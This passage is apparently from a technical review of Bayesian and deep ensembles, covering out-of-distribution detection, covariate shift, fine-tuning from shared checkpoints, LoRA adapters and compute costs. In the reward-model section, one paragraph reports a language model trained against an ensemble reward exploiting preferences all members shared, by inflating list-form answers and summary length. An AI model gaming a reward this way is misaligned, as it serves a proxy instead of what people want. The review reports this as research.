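$$v(x) = k(x,x) - k(x,X)\,[k(X,X)+\sigma^2 I]^{-1}\,k(X,x)$$

The first term is the uncertainty before any data, and the second is how much the data reduce it. Neither term contains the training labels, so for fixed training inputs and noise level, the kernel alone determines where uncertainty is high.

Even with exact Bayesian inference, the kernel determines whether the posterior variance $v(x)$ rises away from the training data. Suppose there is a single noiseless training point $x_1$. The RBF (radial basis function) kernel, $\exp(-|x-x'|^2/2\ell^2)$, gives $v(x) = 1-\exp(-|x-x_1|^2/\ell^2)$. This variance is 0 at the training point, 0.63 at a distance of $\ell$ and almost 1 at $3\ell$, which is ideal for detecting inputs unlike the training data. The kernel $k(x,x')=xx'$ describes straight lines through the origin. If $x_1 \neq 0$, the training point fixes the slope, so $v(x)=0$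 everywhere.

A wide network's kernel depends on its activation function, the non-linear step each unit applies. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, compared several kernels on points from two clusters in a plane. With the RBF kernel, uncertainty was low in the clusters and high elsewhere. With the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network, uncertainty followed the data much less closely. The ReLU kernel's prior variance changes from input to input, and its covariance has no clear relation to the distance between inputs. Cosine activations gave a kernel that behaved much like the RBF kernel.

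They then ran HMC on networks of ordinary width and found similar patterns of uncertainty even at moderate widths. Crude approximation therefore can't fully explain poor detection. If the exact posterior gives low uncertainty on an unfamiliar input, an ensemble that approximates it more closely will too.

There may also be a trade-off between predicting well and recognising unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning found that, on data from a repeating pattern, a periodic kernel had a lower test error than the RBF kernel (0.014 against 0.029, with wide error bars). But the periodic kernel also continued the pattern confidently far beyond the data, so its uncertainty could not be used to detect unfamiliar inputs.

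Most of these demonstrations use regression with one or two input dimensions. They show that Bayesian inference doesn't guarantee detection of inputs unlike the training data, but they don't show how often a large image classifier will miss such inputs.

Li and colleagues argue that as training data accumulate, the posterior narrows and epistemic uncertainty falls, even though unfamiliar inputs are no less common. They fitted a last-layer Laplace approximation to features from a trained ResNet, with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks as the familiar classes. Detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the training set grew, and approached that of a network with fixed weights. The members of an ensemble of separately trained networks might keep disagreeing for longer as data are added, since they also learn different features.

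### Weights that the training data leave undetermined

Bayesian averaging can also fail under covariate shift, when the inputs change but still have a correct label. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, HMC was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for one ordinary network, although HMC was over 5% more accurate on clean images. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) trace this failure to weights that the training data give no information about.

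MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, provides a simple case. Its corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero. In a fully connected network, any first-layer weight attached to such a pixel always gets multiplied by zero, so it never affects a training prediction. If the prior treats this weight $w_0$ as independent of the others, $w_{\text{rest}}$, the posterior splits into two factors:

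$$p(w|D) = p(w_{\text{rest}}|D)\;p(w_0)$$

The posterior distribution of $w_0$ is the same as its prior, so every posterior sample contains a random value for it. Ordinary training with weight decay pushes the same weight to zero. The two networks behave alike on clean digits. But if fog or noise brightens the corners, the ordinary network is unaffected by the change, while each BNN sample multiplies it by random weights and passes the result to the next layer.

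If the prior's standard deviation is 0.1 and a corruption raises 100 normally black pixels to 0.5, these random contributions add up to a random shift in each hidden unit's input, with standard deviation $0.1\times0.5\times\sqrt{100}=0.5$. Averaging generally does not cancel these shifts in a neural network, as it would in a model that is linear in its weights.

The same problem arises whenever some linear combination of the inputs is constant in training but changes later. For convolutional networks, these inputs are small patches of the image. Noise tends to break such regularities, whereas rotating or shifting an image mostly preserves them. The results fit this pattern. HMC was competitive on rotated and shifted digits, but on foggy digits the accuracy of a convolutional BNN with one choice of prior fell to the level of random guessing, while that of a deep ensemble of ten networks stayed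 above 90%.

Deep ensembles avoid the problem because each member is a MAP solution, in which the weights that the training data don't determine are near zero. SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout also stay close to the solutions that ordinary training finds. This probably helps explain the earlier finding that ensembles resembling HMC more closely could do worse on corrupted images.

A better prior also helps. Izmailov and colleagues gave the first-layer weights the prior $\mathcal N(0,\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training inputs and $\epsilon$ is small. This prior keeps weights near zero along input directions that never vary in training. With it, HMC was competitive with deep ensembles on many shifts but still worse than a single ordinary network on images with altered contrast.

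If weight samples react randomly to bright corners, their disagreement could show that the image is unusual, even while it spoils the prediction. Setting the undetermined weights to zero would remove this disagreement, so the repair might make unusual images harder to detect.

### Measure disagreement over all the weight samples

With a Bayesian ensemble, it is easy to discard useful disagreement by accident. Suppose there are $K$ members with $M$ weight samples each. Let $p_{km}$ be the prediction from sample $m$ of member $k$, $\bar p_k$ the member's average and $\bar p$ the overall average. The chain rule for mutual information gives

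$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{KM}\sum_{k,m}H(p_{km})}_{\text{all disagreement}} = \underbrace{H(\bar p)-\frac1K\sum_k H(\bar p_k)}_{\text{between members}} + \underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k\Bigl[H(\bar p_k)-\frac1M\sum_m H(p_{km})\Bigr]}_{\text{within members}}$$

A program that stores only the member averages $\bar p_k$ can compute only the disagreement between members. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) shows that this disagreement can vanish when each member is itself an ensemble of $M$ networks, all trained in the same way from random starts. Each $\bar p_k$ then estimates the same quantity, the expected prediction of a randomly trained network, and converges to it as $M$ grows. The individual networks disagree as much as before, but in the limit all of that disagreement is within members.

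For example, suppose half of all trained networks give the first of two classes a probability of 0.9 and half give it 0.1. With many members, each made of $M$ randomly chosen networks, the total disagreement is 0.531 bits for any $M$. All of it is between members when $M=1$, but that part drops to 0.266 bits for $M=2$, 0.126 for $M=4$ and 0.060 for $M=8$. Someone who measured only this part would conclude that the input had become familiar.

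Kirsch grouped 24 ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 in different ways, ranging from 24 groups of one network to two groups of twelve. As the groups got larger, they disagreed less on images of house numbers, and AUROC slowly declined. Some of that decline may come from having fewer groups to compare. But disagreement also shrank in a small regression problem where the number of groups stayed at ten and their size grew from one network to 64. Kirsch saw the same effect in ensembles of random forests.

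The collapse is less complete in a typical Bayesian ensemble. SWAG or Laplace samples stay near their own member's solution, so the averages $\bar p_k$ converge to different predictions and some disagreement between members remains. It would disappear only if every member covered the same distribution. Comparing only the averages still misses the disagreement within each member. Keeping all $KM$ predictions and computing the left-hand side of the equation captures both kinds of disagreement and needs no extra network runs.

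Kirsch suggests that something similar happens inside wide networks, because their layers already average over many units. In ensembles of ten small networks trained on MNIST, disagreement fell as the networks got wider, but accuracy stayed about the same and AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing rose slightly. Disagreement can shrink on all inputs and still rank them well, so low disagreement does not by itself mean that an ensemble detects unfamiliar inputs poorly.

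### Pushing the members apart

If detection depends on disagreement, one could train the members to differ. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, add a repulsive term to each training step. For member $i$ and step size $\eta$, the update is

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\left[\nabla_{w_i}\log p(w_i|D) - \frac{\sum_j \nabla_{w_i} k(w_i,w_j)}{\sum_j k(w_i,w_j)}\right]$$

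where $k$ is now a measure of similarity between members. The first term is ordinary training, and the second moves a member away from similar ones. As the number of members grows without limit, the ensemble converges in theory to the true posterior, which a plain deep ensemble need not do.

Different weights can produce the same function, so separating the members' weights may add no useful variety. A second version of the method therefore separates the members' outputs on batches of training data. In a one-dimensional regression problem, this version closely matched HMC's high uncertainty between two clusters of data, where a deep ensemble was overconfident.

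The table shows how well networks detected images unlike their training data, with handwritten digits for networks trained on Fashion-MNIST and house numbers for those trained on CIFAR-10. AUROC is in percent, with either total entropy or a measure of disagreement as the score. The last row is for an ensemble whose members have different training settings and no repulsion.

| Ensemble | Fashion-MNIST, entropy | Fashion-MNIST, disagreement | CIFAR-10, entropy | CIFAR-10, disagreement |
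|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 95.8 | 97.5 | 84.3 | 73.6 |
| Repulsion between weights | 96.0 | 97.0 | 83.8 | 73.5 |
| Repulsion between outputs | 97.1 | 98.0 | 79.1 | 75.8 |
| Varied training settings | 96.8 | 98.1 | 78.9 | 74.3 |

Separating the outputs improved detection on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it improved detection by disagreement but made detection by entropy five points worse, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 84.9%. Entropy was the better score there, so the plain deep ensemble remained the best detector. A likely reason is that the method encourages disagreement on training images, which can raise uncertainty on familiar inputs as much as on unfamiliar ones. Varying the training settings gave similar results, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on approximating the posterior.

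Later variants push apart the members' internal features or their gradients with respect to the input, according to *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024). None of these choices removes the objection based on infinite-width networks, because converging to the posterior helps only if the posterior itself is uncertain about inputs unlike the training data.

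### Small training sets

The case for using BNNs is stronger when training data are scarce. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) compares one mean-field BNN, using 500 weight samples, with one ordinary network, but does not test ensembles. The MNIST networks were trained from scratch, and the CIFAR-10 networks started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet. The table shows AUROC averaged over four sets of OOD images.

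| Training images | Ordinary, entropy | BNN, entropy | BNN, mutual information | Accuracy, ordinary → BNN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500, MNIST | 46.8 | 85.8 | 86.7 | 84.2 → 92.6 |
| 1,000, MNIST | 73.3 | 91.8 | 90.4 | 88.3 → 95.2 |
| 5,000, MNIST | 79.4 | 95.6 | 95.3 | 97.0 → 97.9 |
| 5,000, CIFAR-10 | 90.5 | 91.2 | 68.7 | 86.1 → 88.0 |

With 500 training digits, the ordinary network's average was below chance, mainly because it was more confident about characters from other alphabets than about digits. The BNN's advantage shrank from 39 points to 16 as the MNIST training set grew, and was under one point on CIFAR-10, where the prior may have contributed less because of pre-training.

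Part of the BNN's advantage on MNIST probably comes from regularisation, since it was also much more accurate than the ordinary network. The score also matters. With 1,000 digits, the ordinary network's AUROC rose from 73.3 with entropy to 87.0 with a score based on distances to training examples in logit space. The BNN reached 93.8 with the same kind of score. An ensemble of ordinary networks might have come closer to the BNN's result.

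Izmailov and colleagues found that BNNs sampled with HMC could do worse than ordinarily trained networks on very small datasets, because more combinations of inputs happen to be constant in a small sample. Raina and Schmah saw the opposite, possibly because they used a different approximation and different priors.

Mutual information, which is meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty, can detect unfamiliar inputs much less well than total entropy from the same weight samples. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC for photographs of textures was only 56.4, while entropy reached 96.9. Raina and Schmah suspect that the simple Gaussian prior caused the poor result.

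### Detectors that need only one network

An ensemble also has to compete with detectors that use a single trained network. A common one measures how far an input's features, the values in the layer before the logits, lie from those of the training classes. If $h(x)$ is the feature vector, $\mu_c$ the average for class $c$ and $\Sigma$ a shared covariance, the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

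$$d(x) = \min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

This method needs only one network run and doesn't rely on disagreement between ensemble members, but it fails when the network has not learned the features that distinguish the new input. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The training task did not require the network to learn what separates dogs from cats, and the AUROC for detecting the dogs was 0.537, barely above chance. Ensembling may not help much here, because every member learns from the same labels and can make the same confident mistake.

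Even when useful features exist, it is hard to know which ones to use. Li and colleagues found that, on ImageNet networks, computing the distance from only the best set of feature directions raised AUROC by more than ten points on average. But finding that set required examples of the OOD images, and directions that suited one kind of image worked poorly for others. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes that many single-network detectors performed very differently on medical and industrial benchmarks than in the settings where they were developed.

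Across 14 ImageNet models, scores based on one network's outputs accepted over 60% of unfamiliar images on average when thresholds were set to accept 95% of familiar ones. These scores don't distinguish doubt about which class is right from doubt about whether any class is right. A familiar photograph that contains several objects can get a low-confidence prediction, while a striped texture can get a confident label.

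In recent benchmarks, ensembles still detect unfamiliar inputs better than a single network's ordinary uncertainty does. In the ImageNet tests in *probly*, a deep ensemble clearly beat a single ResNet-50 at detecting textures and photographs of plants and animals from another collection. Evidential networks, which are single networks trained to output a distribution over class probabilities, were among the worst methods. But the single ResNet-50 was highly competitive at setting aside familiar images that it would probably misclassify.

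It is less clear which score works best for an ensemble. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared three measures of epistemic uncertainty on CIFAR-10, using deep ensembles, dropout and Laplace approximations. Mutual information separated familiar from unfamiliar images most reliably, though its advantage can depend on the kind of shift. A measure based only on whether the samples chose the same top class did less well, because it is zero whenever they agree on the label, however much their probabilities differ. Total entropy beat disagreement in the CIFAR-10 experiments on repulsive ensembles and small training sets, so both are worth testing on examples of the inputs the system is likely to receive.

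## Does ensembling help when every member starts from the same pre-trained network?

Ensembling networks that start from the same pre-trained network usually helps, but less than ensembling networks that were pre-trained separately. On some language tasks, it barely changes the predictions. In recent tests on large language models, fitting a temperature to one fine-tuned model often improved NLL more than ensembling ten such models.

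Most people who need a classifier now start from a network that somebody else pre-trained on a large general dataset, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller dataset for their own task. *Ex Uno Pluria* (2024) notes that providers usually release only one copy of a large model because pre-training costs so much. An ensemble fine-tuned from that one copy lacks the random starts that make the members of a deep ensemble differ. Its members still see the data in different orders, and each often has a new final layer with its own random weights. But if fine-tuning changes the other weights only slightly, all the members may end up in the same mode and make nearly the same predictions.

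### Members in one basin

Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, measured how much accuracy an ensemble loses when all its members start from the same pre-trained network. They took five ResNets pre-trained independently on ImageNet and built ensembles of five by fine-tuning either one network five times or each network once. Separate pre-training raised accuracy from 85.7% to 86.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 62.2% to 64.7% on SUN-397, a set of photographs of 397 kinds of scene. On CIFAR-10, where both ensembles exceeded 97%, the difference was only 0.2 points. The gaps on CIFAR-100 and SUN-397 were smaller when the pre-training used no labels.

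They also measured accuracy along the straight line between the weights of two members. When both members had started from the same pre-trained network, accuracy never dropped much along the line, so these members lay in the same basin.

It is hard to push the members further apart without losing the benefit of pre-training. Sadrtdinov and colleagues tried repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate to collect several networks from one run. Small increases produced networks too similar to be worth averaging, while large ones moved the networks out of the basin, where they lost the benefit of pre-training and each became less accurate. They got better results by fine-tuning one network fully and then starting every other member from it. This closed about four fifths of the gap on SUN-397, although on CIFAR-10 with labelled pre-training it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

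*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that on language tasks, fine-tuned copies of one pre-trained model could end up in a few different loss basins. Models in the same basin tended to generalise to shifted data in similar ways.

### Text classifiers that hardly disagree

Ensembling had very little effect on the two text datasets in Seligmann and colleagues' comparison, described earlier. For both datasets, they fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model. The CivilComments task is to recognise toxic online comments, and the main score is accuracy on the demographic group for which the model does worst. The Amazon task is to predict a star rating from the text of a review, and the test reviews are by reviewers who are not in the training data. The ensembles had four members on CivilComments and five on Amazon. The table shows the single model before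 each arrow and the ensemble after it. Accuracy is in percent, and negative calibration errors again mean overconfidence.

| Method | CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | CivilComments, worst-group signed calibration error | Amazon, accuracy | Amazon, signed calibration error | Amazon, NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 42.0 → 41.9 | −35.3 → −34.9 | 65.5 → 65.9 | −6.7 → −5.8 | 0.815 → 0.800 |
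| Monte Carlo dropout | 32.6 → 32.6 | −41.7 → −41.2 | 65.7 → 66.0 | −1.9 → −1.2 | 0.789 → 0.780 |
| SWAG | 44.8 → 42.9 | −18.4 → −18.3 | 63.9 → 64.6 | +3.1 → +4.0 | 0.840 → 0.828 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 42.4 → 42.0 | −34.7 → −34.8 | 65.4 → 65.9 | −6.7 → −5.8 | 0.816 → 0.800 |
| Last-layer mean-field | 53.7 → 52.5 | −36.1 → −33.8 | 69.5 → 70.9 | −15.4 → −10.5 | 0.898 → 0.748 |

On Amazon, ensembling clearly helped the mean-field method, raising its accuracy by 1.4 points, cutting its overconfidence by a third and giving it the lowest NLL of any method. It lowered the NLL of the first four methods by less than 0.02, compared with 0.45 for ordinary networks on the wildlife photographs. Seligmann and colleagues conclude that ensembles bring no benefit when every member starts from the same pre-trained network, which is nearly right for those four methods but not for the mean-field ensemble.

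Mean-field networks were also far more accurate than ordinary ones before any ensembling, and only the rank-1 variational method matched them. Seligmann and colleagues tested two possible reasons, but the cause remains unclear. Weaker weight decay made the ordinary network more accurate on CivilComments, but still less accurate than the mean-field one. Restricting dropout or SWAG to the last layer on Amazon gave no similar gain, so treating only that layer as uncertain is not enough to produce it.

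Seligmann and colleagues' image classifiers also started from a shared checkpoint, with only the final layers initialised differently, but ensembling still raised accuracy by several points. They suspect that the text members converged to one mode while the image members did not. They doubt that the length of training explains this, because the wildlife image networks received 97,000 weight updates and the CivilComments text networks received 84,000. They attribute the failure on text to the task and the architecture, and add that it may be specific to DistilBERT, the only language model they tried.

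The size of each update matters as well as the number, however. The learning rate was $10^{-5}$ on both text datasets, compared with an initial $10^{-4}$ on the satellite and cell images. These experiments used the Adam optimiser, whose step size is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so the text members probably stayed much closer to their common start. The image tasks may also have required more new learning. Pre-training on everyday photographs provides few features for recognising genetic treatments of cells, so the members can learn different ones, whereas DistilBERT already represents much of what is needed to judge a review.

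A lack of room for improvement can't be the whole explanation. In the worst CivilComments group, ordinary networks were overconfident by 35 points, and ensembling reduced this by less than one point. The members must have made largely the same confident mistakes.

### Reward models with separate pre-training

The most direct test of separate pre-training on language models used reward models, which score a response by how much people are likely to prefer it. Developers use these scores to train a language model or to choose among its responses. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pre-trained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each copy five times. They could then compare ensembles whose five members differed in pre-training with ensembles whose five members differed only in fine-tuning.

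Human preferences between two responses determine only the difference between their scores, so two reward models can predict the same preferences and still score responses on different scales. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that pulls scores towards zero, which makes the models' scores comparable enough to combine.

The 25 models of each size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but they differed much more when picking the best of 16 summaries of a Reddit post. Two of the largest models, with 3 billion weights, made the same choice 57% of the time if they shared their pre-training and 40% if they did not, compared with 6% for random choices. Fine-tuning alone therefore produced a lot of disagreement, and separate pre-training produced more.

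The next table shows how much this helped, as win rates in percent. The ensemble averaged its members' scores to pick the best of 64 summaries, and a larger reward model judged whether that summary beat one from the original language model.

| Size of reward model | Single model | Five fine-tunings | Five pre-trainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million weights | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| 770 million weights | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
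| 3 billion weights | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |

Varying only the fine-tuning gave about two fifths of the gain from varying the pre-training. The share was larger on dialogues with an assistant, where the win rate was 77.9% for a single 3-billion-weight model, 80.5% for an ensemble of five fine-tunings and 81.6% for an ensemble of five pre-trainings. The judge was trained on the same preference data and might share the models' errors, so Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the comparison with a separate language model, PaLM 2, as judge. Both kinds of ensemble still beat single models. The advantage of separate pre-training was significant for summaries but not for dialogues.

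Even separate pre-training did not produce enough variety to catch every error. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model to maximise the ensemble's average score, it learned to exploit preferences that all the members shared. The share of assistant answers in list form rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data, and summaries doubled in length. As with the eye scans, disagreement between members does not reveal errors they all share.

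*Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) also found that varying the pre-training gave better ensembles than varying the fine-tuning when task data were scarce. It varied the pre-training in ways such as using networks of different sizes and networks pre-trained on different parts of a dataset. Few organisations can pre-train a large model five times, but fine-tuning several different public models could serve a similar purpose.

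### Low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning several full copies of a large language model takes a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces this by freezing the pre-trained weights and training a small correction to them. For a layer with a frozen weight matrix $W_0$ of size $n\times d$, it learns a matrix $B$ of size $n\times r$ and a matrix $A$ of size $r\times d$, and uses

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

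The rank $r$ is small, often 8. Training usually starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so every adapted network starts out identical to the pre-trained one.

In a layer with $n=d=4096$, the frozen matrix $W_0$ has 16,777,216 weights. With $r=8$, $A$ and $B$ have 32,768 weights each, so one adapter has 65,536, or 0.4% of the layer. An ensemble of ten adapters stores 655,360 weights on top of a single copy of $W_0$. It runs the network once with each adapter and averages the probabilities.

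Laplace-LoRA instead fits a Gaussian around one trained adapter. A full covariance matrix for this layer's adapter would have $65{,}536^2$, or 4.3 billion, entries. The method, described in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025), approximates the curvature for each of $A$ and $B$ as a Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, with sizes $4096\times4096$ and $8\times8$. These four matrices still hold 33.6 million numbers, twice as many as the frozen layer, so Laplace-LoRA compresses them further. It also has to compute gradients through the network for every prediction.

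Variational adapters learn their uncertainty during training. BLoB, short for Bayesian LoRA by Backprop, applies mean-field variational inference to $A$ and keeps $B$ fixed at prediction time:

$$W = W_0 + B(A_\mu + A_\sigma\odot\epsilon)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and the standard deviations $A_\sigma$ bring the example layer to 98,304 trained numbers. ScalaBL places the noise on only $r$ numbers between the two matrices:

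$$W = W_0 + B\,\mathrm{diag}(s_\mu + s_\sigma\odot\epsilon)\,A$$

It needs 65,552 numbers for the layer, including eight means and eight standard deviations. Training-free Bayesianization (TFB) adds as much noise as possible to a finished adapter without noticeably worsening the fit to a reference dataset.

Newer variants mostly change where the noise enters. *BaLoRA* (2026) scales the noise on each entry of $A$ by that entry's size and lets the amount of noise depend on the input. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) describes a method that randomly masks parts of the adapter's rank and averages over ten masks for each prediction. All of these methods describe variation around one adapter, so they are single-mode approximations.

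### Ten adapters or one

Early results favoured ensembles of adapters. *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (2023) reports that they were more accurate and better calibrated than a single adapter on commonsense questions, using models with up to 13 billion weights. They also beat ensembles of last layers and Monte Carlo dropout, and strong weight decay typically improved them further.

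More recent results in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) are less favourable. The paper compares ten ordinary adapters with single Bayesian adapters and with one ordinary adapter that has a fitted temperature, on Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The methods that sample weights used ten samples. The table shows results for the 8-billion-weight model. ARC-Challenge has multiple-choice science questions, and Winogrande asks which of two words fits a sentence.

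| Method | ARC-Challenge, ECE (%) | ARC-Challenge, NLL | Winogrande, NLL, 640 training examples | Winogrande, NLL, 10,234 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter | 7.9 | 0.833 | 2.614 | 0.362 |
| One adapter, rescaled | 2.8 | 0.277 | 0.583 | 0.369 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 7.9 | 0.839 | 2.373 | 0.359 |
| Ten adapters | 6.5 | 0.640 | 1.803 | 0.358 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 42.9 | 0.853 | 0.605 | 0.338 |
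| BLoB | 3.0 | 0.258 | 0.613 | 0.356 |
| ScalaBL | 3.6 | 0.264 | 0.648 | 0.390 |
| TFB | 6.5 | 0.578 | 1.867 | 0.361 |

With 640 training examples, one adapter was right on 76% of the Winogrande questions but had an NLL of 2.614. Always giving both words 50% would have an NLL of 0.693, so the adapter must have given its wrong answers extremely high probabilities. Averaging the predictions of ten adapters lowered the NLL by 0.8, which shows that they disagreed substantially despite their common start. But the ensemble's NLL was still much higher than 0.693, while rescaling one adapter's outputs with a single temperature lowered its NLL to 0.583. With 10,234 training examples, these differences almost disappeared.

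Temperature scaling had an advantage on Winogrande because Samplawski and colleagues fitted the temperature on 30,164 labelled examples. Someone with that many labels and only 640 training examples would do better to train on more of them. On ARC-Challenge, though, 299 validation questions were enough for the rescaled adapter to come close to BLoB.

Laplace-LoRA was inconsistent. Its ECE of 42.9% on ARC-Challenge must come mainly from underconfidence, because a model with 88% accuracy can be overconfident by at most 12 points on average. Four of the five researchers also developed ScalaBL, but it did not consistently score better than BLoB.

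The benchmark may underrate ensembles. Earlier sections recommend rescaling the averaged prediction, but Samplawski and colleagues did not do this, although they did rescale a single adapter. On a task of matching a plotted curve to its equation, the ensemble's NLL was 0.132 and a single adapter's was 0.092. Averaging predictions cannot raise NLL above the members' average, so the ensemble's members must have been weaker than the separately trained adapters.

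Ensembles did well in some cases. With the 14-billion-weight model and 2,558 Winogrande examples, an ensemble of ten adapters had the lowest NLL of any method, 0.360, compared with 0.391 for ScalaBL and 0.491 for the rescaled adapter. On math questions about diagrams, with an 8-billion-weight model that also reads images, ensembling raised accuracy from 51% to 57%, slightly below ScalaBL's 58%.

Samplawski and colleagues did not ensemble the Bayesian adapters. The mean-field ensemble on Amazon reviews suggests that doing so could help, but that experiment used DistilBERT, a far smaller model than theirs, and treated only the last layer as uncertain.

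### Unfamiliar inputs and choosing what to label

Ensembling ten adapters also did little to improve calibration when the subject changed. In one test, Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3 model on elementary science questions and then gave it harder physics questions with four options. Its accuracy was 27%, close to chance. ECE was 37.9% for one adapter and 35.2% for ten, compared with 19.3% for the temperature-scaled adapter and 16.1% for BLoB. The temperature-scaled adapter's ECE had been only 5.6% on the elementary science questions, so the temperature correction carried over only in part.

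They also added heavy noise to medical images and measured confidence on the questions that a larger model then got wrong. Confidence stayed high with a single ordinary adapter but was much lower with the variational adapters, TFB and Laplace-LoRA. The rescaled adapter was again competitive.

These tests show whether confidence falls on difficult inputs, but not whether uncertainty separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) tested this with image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, using CIFAR-10 images and pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs. Sixteen adapters detected these better than one adapter did. But one adapter beat an ensemble of 16 separate networks, so in this case training fewer weights mattered more than having several members.

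Bayesian adapters and ensembles had a clearer advantage in active learning, where a model chooses which examples a person should label next. Samplawski and colleagues began with ten labelled examples of the curve-matching task and added ten per round. The ordinary and rescaled single adapters chose examples by total entropy, and the other methods used mutual information. Every method that used mutual information except Laplace-LoRA reached a lower NLL than the single adapters. ScalaBL did best, and the ten-adapter ensemble also did well. Laplace-LoRA probably failed because it had too few examples to estimate the curvature well.

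## How much time and memory do training and prediction take?

Training an ensemble of $K$ networks takes about $K$ times as much compute as training one, whether or not the members are Bayesian. Making the members Bayesian mainly slows down prediction, because each weight sample usually needs its own run of the network. SWAG also needs far more memory. Tuning the Bayesian members can take more compute than training them.

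### What each method stores and computes

Let $P$ be the number of weights in one network, $P_L$ the number in its last layer, $E$ the number of training epochs (passes through the training data) and $R$ the rank of SWAG. As before, $S$ is the total number of weight samples, divided among the members. The table is based on formulas in the appendix to Jordahn and colleagues' paper, which leave out constant factors, but it restores the constants for storage.

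| Ensemble of | Numbers stored | Network runs per prediction | Training epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | $KP$ | $K$ | $KE$ |
| Dropout networks | $KP$ | $S$ | $KE$ |
| Mean-field BNNs | $2KP$ | $S$ | $KE$ |
| SWAG models | $K(R+2)P$ | $S$ | $K(E+R)$ |
| Last-layer Laplace models | $K(P+P_L^2)$ | $K$, plus $S$ runs of the last layer | $K(E+1)$ |

Setting $K=1$ gives the compute and memory needed for a single BNN. An ensemble of 20 BNNs with 200 weight samples in total needs as many network runs for prediction as one BNN with 200 samples. If the total number of samples stays fixed, adding members therefore increases training compute and storage but not prediction compute. In a deep ensemble, each extra member increases all three. HMC, covered in a later section, takes far more compute to train than any method in the table.

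These formulas give total compute, which can be very different from elapsed time. Ensemble members train independently, so five processors can train five members in about the time one processor needs to train one. The total compute is still five times as large, and so is the cost of renting processors by the hour. The $S$ runs for a prediction can also happen in parallel, but a member's extra SWAG epochs can only start after its ordinary training has finished.

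At prediction time, SWAG also has to draw each set of weights by multiplying $R$ stored vectors by random numbers, which takes about $RP$ multiplications. A program can spread this work over a large batch of inputs, but not if inputs arrive one at a time. If the network uses batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using averages from the training data, SWAG also has to recompute those averages for every weight sample. Jordahn and colleagues avoided this by using a different kind of normalisation.

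### Memory for five large networks

WRN-28-10, a Wide ResNet that Jordahn and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, has about 36.5 million weights. A 32-bit number takes four bytes, so one copy of the weights takes 146 MB. Five ordinary networks take 0.73 GB, and five mean-field BNNs take 1.46 GB.

SWAG with rank 25 stores 27 vectors of this size for each member: the average weights, the variances and 25 deviations. Each member takes 3.94 GB, and five take 19.7 GB, as much as 135 ordinary networks. Jordahn and colleagues used rank 100 for their smaller networks. At that rank, five WRN-28-10 members would take about 74 GB.

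Last-layer Laplace can also need a lot of memory. The last layer of this network connects 640 features to ten classes, so it has 6,400 weights. Their covariance matrix has 41 million entries, which is more than the number of weights in the whole network. Five members would take 1.55 GB in total. With 100 classes, the matrix would have 4.1 billion entries and take 16.4 GB per member. Jordahn and colleagues ran short of memory with WRN-28-10 and kept only the matrix's diagonal, which adds almost nothing to the network's size.

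They recommend last-layer methods when there isn't enough memory for many members. When there is, they recommend adding ordinary members.

### Twenty network runs or two hundred

In tests by Jordahn and colleagues, a prediction took 20 network runs with a deep ensemble of 20 and 200 with a SWAG ensemble, one for each weight sample. A last-layer Laplace ensemble of 20 also used 200 samples, but it runs only the last layer 200 times and the earlier layers 20 times. In WRN-28-10, the last layer has less than 0.02% of the weights, so prediction takes little more compute than with a deep ensemble.

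Last-layer Laplace can predict without sampling by using the closed-form approximation described earlier for Laplace mixtures. With 20 members on CIFAR-10, this gave an NLL of 0.147, compared with 0.146 for sampling. However, the prior has to be chosen using the same approximation. When the prior was chosen for sampling, the closed-form predictions had an NLL of 0.307.

Jordahn and colleagues trained each ordinary network on CIFAR-100 for up to 100 epochs, and SWAG then took another 100, so one SWAG model takes about as many epochs to train as two ordinary networks. The two ordinary networks together had a lower NLL than the SWAG model (0.885 compared with 0.960). They also needed two runs per prediction instead of 200, and stored two vectors of weights instead of 102.

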